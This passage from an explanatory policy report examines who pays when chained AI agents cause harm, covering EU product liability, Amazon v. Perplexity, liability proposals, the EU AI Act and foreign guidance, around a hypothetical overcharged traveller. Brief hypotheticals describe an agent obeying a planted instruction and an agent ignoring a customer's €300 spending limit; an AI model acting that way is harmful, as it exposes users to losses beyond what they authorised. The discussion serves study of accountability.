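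The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. The log entry for Ana's payment is from 5 December, so her case would fall under the old rules even if an agent had deleted her photos. But an agent legally counts as a new product once an update substantially modifies it, so an assistant on an old laptop could come under the new rules later.

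For harms that the directive does cover, the claimant gets considerable help proving her case. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form she can understand. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that what she can't prove is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

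Missing logs can also shift the burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if the law required the product to record information about its operation and the product had no means of doing so. The EU AI Act requires logging for some high-risk systems, but an ordinary travel assistant probably isn't one of them. If no law required B to keep a log and none exists, the company hasn't refused to disclose anything. A company therefore risks more by destroying or withholding evidence than by never collecting it, which gives it a reason to keep few records. The rule on excessive difficulty reduces this incentive, though Ana would still need some evidence that a defect was likely.

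Under the directive, a manufacturer is responsible for components that it integrates or allows others to integrate, but it does not become responsible merely because its product makes a connection technically possible. A's vendor would therefore not become liable for B just by supporting A2A, though it could be liable if it presented B as part of its own assistant. The directive uses the example of a smart television that the manufacturer advertises with a video app. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect in the app even though the buyer has to download it from another company.

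A manufacturer is no less liable for a defect because an attacker exploited it. If an agent obeyed a planted instruction because it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, its vendor couldn't avoid liability by blaming the attacker. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects introduced later by software updates they control. Free software developed outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for it.

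EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December, but protection may not start everywhere at the same time. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany is well advanced while Spain is at an early stage. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft law at the start of December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

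Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. Its Law Commission is consulting on the question until 14 January 2027. The commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters the website?

When an agent visits another company's website, courts may also have to decide whether the user or the agent's provider is the one using it. The clearest US example involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity's management that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome on its site, but Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the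 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so they concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

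The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser. But they stressed that they weren't setting general legal rules for agents. The result might be different if Perplexity's own servers contacted Amazon or if the assistant needed less direction from its user.

The litigation has not yet reached a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*,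 2026). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

The reasoning in the August ruling would protect A's vendor from a hacking claim if A runs on Ana's laptop and signs in to her travel account from there. But if Ana is the one using the website, she may also be the one breaking its rules. In September, Amazon warned people who sent Meta's agent to its shop that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

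Amazon seems more interested in stopping its competitors than in suing its customers. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. Contract claims can still be expensive for companies that make such tools. hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won on appeal against LinkedIn under the hacking law, but later agreed to a judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

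### Proposals for dividing liability

The product rules don't cover financial losses, and a claim based on fault can fail because the victim can't see inside the companies' systems. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a renewed European approach. Parties in the Parliament disagree about AI liability rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member who compared the issue to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovation.

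Italy has acted alone through Decree 160/2026, which has been in force since 30 September and gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Victims can also claim directly from a company's liability insurer. These measures make it easier to bring a claim, but they don't settle which of several companies ought to pay. Lawyers and policymakers have proposed several answers.

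#### Agency law as a model

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), draws on the rules for human agents. Whether the agent is a human or an AI, the person who delegates a task knows less than the agent, can't specify every step and has to worry about whose interests the agent serves. Agency law has long dealt with these problems by requiring agents to follow instructions, act loyally and disclose conflicts of interest. If lawmakers imposed similar duties on A's vendor, the vendor couldn't secretly steer Ana towards a travel company that paid it a commission.

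Kolt also sees limits to the analogy. Incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways to control agents, may work poorly on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. Penalties can still influence the company behind the software.

Agency law is least helpful when several companies contribute to a harm. If all three checkers belong to the payment firm, that firm is responsible for them. If they belong to three different companies, each is responsible for its own, but agency law doesn't provide a way to divide the €180 among them.

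#### Strict liability for deployers

Another proposal would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Suppose B drops the customer's limit in one of every 1,000 bookings, and each mistake costs the customer €180 on average, for an expected loss of 18 cents per booking. A check that costs 5 cents per booking and catches nine out of ten mistakes prevents about 16 cents of that loss. A travel company that has to pay for the mistakes therefore saves about 11 cents per booking by installing the check. If customers bear the losses, the company spends 5 cents per booking on the check and gains nothing directly.

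The rule would also spare Ana an argument about whether the company should have tested B more thoroughly. But Ana is arguably the deployer of A if it runs on her private laptop. A rule that covered every deployer would make her strictly liable to the travel company if A booked seats nobody wanted. Lawmakers could limit the rule to businesses, which can spread the cost over many customers.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the agent must still have caused the harm. If three companies each run a checker, each company could argue that the payment would have gone through without its checker's approval. The rule would need to be extended to treat all three checkers as causes, using reasoning similar to that about the parked car.

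#### Liability for providers or platform vendors

A provider can correct a fault in thousands of agents at once, while each deployer can only protect itself. A platform vendor can build in spending limits, logs and a reliable stop button. Holding providers and platform vendors liable would give the job of preventing harm to the companies that can do it at the lowest cost. Victims would also have an identifiable defendant that can probably afford to pay, even if an investigator can't find the faulty step.

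But a provider doesn't control everything its model does after a sale. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the provider shaped an agent through the model's training, and the owner shaped it through instructions, permissions and settings. If the travel company told B to ignore customers' limits, it would be unfair to make the model's provider pay. The provider might also respond to this liability by restricting what its own customers can do.

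Platform vendors have another reason to restrict connections between agents. If A's vendor had to pay for mistakes by any agent A contacted, it might allow connections only to a few large travel companies. That could protect Ana from some errors but leave her with less choice and higher prices. It would be fairer to make the vendor liable for its own agent and for those it presents as part of its service, much as the EU's product rules do.

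If all three checkers used the same provider's model, holding that provider liable would avoid having to divide the loss. If each used a different provider's model, the loss would still have to be divided, but among three providers instead of three deployers.

#### Shared liability with insurance

Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies. That company can then recover part of the money from the others. Ana could collect €180 from the travel company, which could then seek a share from the payment firm. The EU's product liability rules already work this way when several manufacturers are liable for the same damage.

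Joint liability suits harms with no single cause better than the other proposals, because Ana wouldn't have to know each company's share. If three companies with one checker each were jointly liable, she could collect the full €180 from one of them, and each might end up paying €60. A measure of each agent's causal responsibility could help settle the shares, but the companies might just agree on them in advance. Without joint liability, she might have to make three separate claims for €60 each, which few people would bother to do.

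The main objection is that a company may have to pay for others' mistakes, especially when those at fault are bankrupt or abroad. Small firms might therefore stay out of agent chains. Insurance reduces this risk. If B handles a million bookings a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, at an average loss of €180, the expected loss is €180,000 a year, which an insurer can cover for a regular premium. The insurer could charge less if the company keeps good records and enforces customers' limits outside the model.

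However, agents' mistakes may be less independent than car accidents. If a faulty update made B overcharge every customer by €180 for one day, the loss would be about €490,000, more than two and a half years of normal losses. If the same update reached many companies, one insurer could face all their claims at once. Some insurers may prefer to avoid this risk. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Compulsory insurance would therefore work only if insurers were willing to offer it at a price companies could afford.

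#### Legal personality for agents

Lawmakers could also make the agent itself liable. Companies can own property, make contracts and be sued, even though they aren't human. An agent with similar status could have its own fund or insurance policy, and victims could claim from it without finding out who had made a mistake. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but in 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI systems.

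When a harm has no single cause, each of the three checkers could pay into a common fund. But a fund owned by the companies can achieve the same thing, and any fund can pay out only what someone has put in. If B held €100, Ana would still lose €80 unless another person or company had to cover the rest.

Legal personality could also make accountability worse. The travel company could give its riskiest work to an agent with almost no money, keep the profits and start a new agent when that money ran out. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for abusing a company in this way, but victims would first have to prove the abuse.

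## What regulators and standards bodies require

Regulators can act before a harm happens, by requiring companies to keep records and to give people a way to intervene, while courts decide who pays afterward. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed, binding rules of this kind, but the strictest cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

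The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways in which a system becomes high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Or its provider can intend it for one of the sensitive uses in a list called Annex III, which includes hiring, education, access to essential services and policing. Four articles then matter most for accountability:

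| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider, with measures that the deployer may have to carry out | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

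Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people recognise new risks or substantial changes, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

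Providers of other systems have to work out for themselves what their logs should contain. *Record-keeping*, a guide to complying with Article 12, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The article doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or an identifier shared between companies, so a log could comply and still lack a field needed to settle a dispute.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to detect malfunctions, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which rules out a button that leaves a task dangerously half-finished. But the article doesn't require approval before each action or limit how many cases one reviewer may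 handle.

Under Article 26, deployers must give their reviewers training, authority and support. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The minimum storage period for logs is six months, which is fairly short. Ana has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment to her bank, and by then a company could lawfully have deleted the log.

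### The new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Lawmakers cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons. Companies that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But in May 2026, only three of these standards had reached public consultation and most were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

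Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. An assistant that gains new abilities every few months might lose the exemption quickly, but the regulation doesn't specify how large a change has to be to end it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

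### Whether Ana's assistant is high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, but it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies for which outside assessors can seek official approval.

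Rebooking a flight isn't an Annex III use, and an overcharge of €180 doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety. An agent sold only for travel bookings would therefore not be high-risk. But A is a general assistant. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

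An exclusion buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. If A's vendor promotes it as a helper for everything on the laptop, A could be high-risk because it can sort job applications, even if Ana uses it only for travel. That reading would cover many general assistants, and the Commission may soften it. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

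Even classifying A as high-risk would give Ana only limited help. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so nobody has a deployer's duties to monitor A and keep its logs when it runs on her private laptop. The vendor would still have to build in logging and a stop button, but it would only have to keep logs under its control, which may not include a file stored on Ana's laptop. The travel company would have none of these duties for B, the agent that lost her limit, unless B was itself high-risk.

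Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The European Commission (2026) named AI agents alongside chatbots in its July guidelines on transparency. If A phoned Ana's hotel, A's provider would have to make sure the receptionist knew that the caller was a machine. The duty doesn't cover a message from A to B, because it protects people.

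### The same chain screens job applicants

Suppose Ana's employer has 200 applicants for a job. On her work laptop, she asks A to choose ten to interview. A sends the applications to B, which now belongs to a recruitment firm, and B asks C, a testing company's agent, to score them. C gives a very low score to one qualified applicant, who is then rejected.

Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people, and scoring applicants normally involves profiling. Dividing the work among three agents doesn't avoid the rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. The system remains high-risk even if Ana makes the final decision.

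Once the rules apply, the duties would probably fall as follows:

| Company | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer | Assign reviewers, monitor the system, keep its own logs, tell applicants about the system |
| Recruitment firm | Provider of B, and possibly also its deployer | Manage risks, document and assess B, build in logs and human oversight |
| Testing company | Provider of C, or supplier of a component | Provider duties for C, or a written agreement to give the recruitment firm information and technical access |
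| A's vendor | Provider, if A's intended purpose includes hiring | The same provider duties for A |

If A's vendor has clearly ruled out using A for hiring, an employer that does so anyway can become the provider. Data Protection Report notes that this can happen to an organisation that has developed nothing itself, or one that sets up an agent to sift CVs. The employer would then have to prepare technical documentation, assess the system and register it before use, although the employer can't see inside A.

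Normally, the original provider must help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and allowing tests. The Omnibus exempts a provider that clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. This is reasonable towards the provider but harsh on an employer that didn't read the conditions. An employer is better off using a system intended for hiring.

### Where the Act's roles fit poorly

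A provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components. The recruitment firm can have one in place if it chose the testing company months earlier, but nobody will have negotiated one if B finds C through an Agent Card that afternoon. Treating all three agents as one system is also difficult, because no company designed or sold the combination. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could clarify who the provider is.

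The companies' logs may also be hard to link, because each company keeps the records it controls and the Act doesn't require a common identifier. The rejected applicant will be able to ask the employer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. But if the employer received only a ranking from B, it may not know that C's score was the reason.

The chain can also have several regulators. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. If A's provider made its model but the providers of B and C did not make theirs, the AI Office would supervise A, and national authorities would supervise B, C and the employer, which is the deployer.

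The Omnibus lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to explain their systems and to retain the data it needs to check whether they comply. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an applicant seeking compensation, or Ana seeking her €180, couldn't rely on it to obtain the missing log.

Better engineering could make existing duties easier to carry out. Besanson's design, SARC, turns a legal duty into a rule that software checks while the agent runs. For the hiring chain, a rule could hold every rejection until a named reviewer confirms it. The system would record which rules applied, where it checked them, the result and the response. Besanson stresses that SARC doesn't certify legal compliance, because the software can't check whether the rule correctly expresses the law. SARC also works only where the software can block an action, so the employer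 couldn't use it to stop a rejection that C sent from its own server.

The Commission has begun to look at agents more closely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible topic for their work on 16 November. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and what they changed in response. However, these questions are about the companies' most powerful models and do not address cases such as a recruitment firm connecting three ordinary agents.

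### Singapore, the Five Eyes, NIST and China

Singapore chose to issue guidance rather than legislate, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deploying it, give it an identity linked to someone responsible, and define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, typically a payment or something irreversible. It also recommends checking regularly whether human oversight still works, which the experiments with approval requests suggest is necessary.

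The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in spring 2026. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and prioritizing reversible actions over efficiency. Each agent should have a verified identity and short-lived credentials, and should encrypt its communication with other agents. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The gateway outside B described earlier would be one way to follow that advice.

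The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The work began with a request for information on security, a concept paper on identity and authorisation, and plans for discussions with industry about obstacles to adoption. In the concept paper, NIST asks how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. Both questions matter in Ana's case, but the paper doesn't require anyone to keep a log.

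China combines binding general laws with softer rules for agents. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and its Personal Information Protection Law generally requires consent or another legal basis for using personal data. In 2025, Chinese industry associations published voluntary standards under which phone agents shouldn't use accessibility functions to operate other companies' apps, and need authorisation from both the user and the app. A May 2026 policy document from the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies supports users' right to know what agents do and to make the final decision.

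On the question raised by the Doubao phone, the voluntary standards side with the app companies.

| | Legal force | Logging | Human oversight | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | People can monitor, override and stop the system | No specific format or shared identifier |
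| Singapore | Voluntary | Monitoring and logs, with attention to risky actions | Approval at defined checkpoints | Tests of agents working together |
| Five Eyes | Voluntary | Records that help people trace decisions | Human approval for high-impact actions | Verified identities and encryption |
| NIST initiative | None; early work on voluntary standards | Questions about tamper-proof logs | Questions about linking actions to human authorisation | Support for open protocols, no required message format |
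| China | General laws bind; agent standards are voluntary | Network logs for at least six months | User consent and final decision | Permission from the user and the app |

None of the five requires B to pass on Ana's limit or to record that it received one. The Five Eyes advice comes closest to protecting messages between agents, but encryption would protect the incorrect request "charge €480" just as well as a correct one.

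### Commitments to the White House

Several American AI companies also signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

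These commitments affect deployed agents only indirectly, at least until the standards are more detailed. An auditor might examine how OpenAI tests a model before release, and better testing could make every agent built on that model safer. But nothing announced so far requires the auditor to check an agent's logs on a customer's laptop or the messages it exchanges with a travel company. Microsoft and Apple, which make two of the three operating systems discussed earlier, aren't among the six companies, and the travel company and the payment firm have made no commitments.

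### Should the law require logs that fit together?

The best argument for binding rules is that the company that pays for a log often isn't the one that benefits from it. If B records the €300 limit, the record helps Ana and may prove the travel company's mistake. The EU's product liability rules can give a company a reason to keep few records. Reid and colleagues describe gaps in coordination that neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can close, though they don't recommend particular laws.

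Common records would also help authorities find mistakes that nobody reports. If B loses the limit in one of every 1,000 bookings, an authority could find the pattern by comparing records from many bookings, even though each affected customer sees only one odd charge. The authority could then order the travel company to fix B before more customers lose money.

Financial markets show that activity can be traced across competing firms. In May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to reconstruct the trading from separate records. The Securities and Exchange Commission responded in 2012 with a rule requiring exchanges and brokers to report orders to a shared system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which can link the steps of an order from one firm to the next. An investigator would want to do the same with the actions of AI agents that message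 one another.

But brokers didn't start reporting until 2020, and the system's annual cost rose to about $250 million, several times the original estimate. Agents would be harder to cover because they do far more kinds of things than buy and sell shares.

Cost is therefore a serious objection. Changing the software and proving that it complies each cost more than storage. If these two tasks cost every company €50,000 a year, a travel company with a million annual bookings would pay 5 cents per booking, while one with 10,000 would pay €5. A uniform duty could push small companies out of agent chains or make them dependent on a large platform.

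Surveillance is a stronger objection. A central collection of agents' records could show where people travel, which doctors they see and what they buy. Police or intelligence services would want access, and thieves would need to break into only one system. The US audit trail met similar objections, and in 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed firms to stop reporting most customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Compulsory logs for agents should stay with the companies and on users' own devices, and disclosure should cover only the events in a dispute or a specific investigation.

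A law could also require the wrong standard. If lawmakers had chosen IBM's Agent Communication Protocol in early summer 2025, they would have required a protocol that merged into A2A in August. A detailed format written into law now would probably be out of date before most companies adopted it.

This is a good reason not to prescribe a format yet, but a weak reason to require nothing, because companies can keep a record of a customer's limit, the amount charged, any approval and a reference to the previous step under any protocol. A law could start with payments, deletions and important decisions about people. It could require each company to pass on the customer's conditions and give the person affected a copy of the relevant record. Small companies could use a free reference tool instead of building their own.

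In Ana's case, the travel company would have to keep A's message stating the €300 limit and show it to her on request. It could store the message in any format that she and the payment firm could read.
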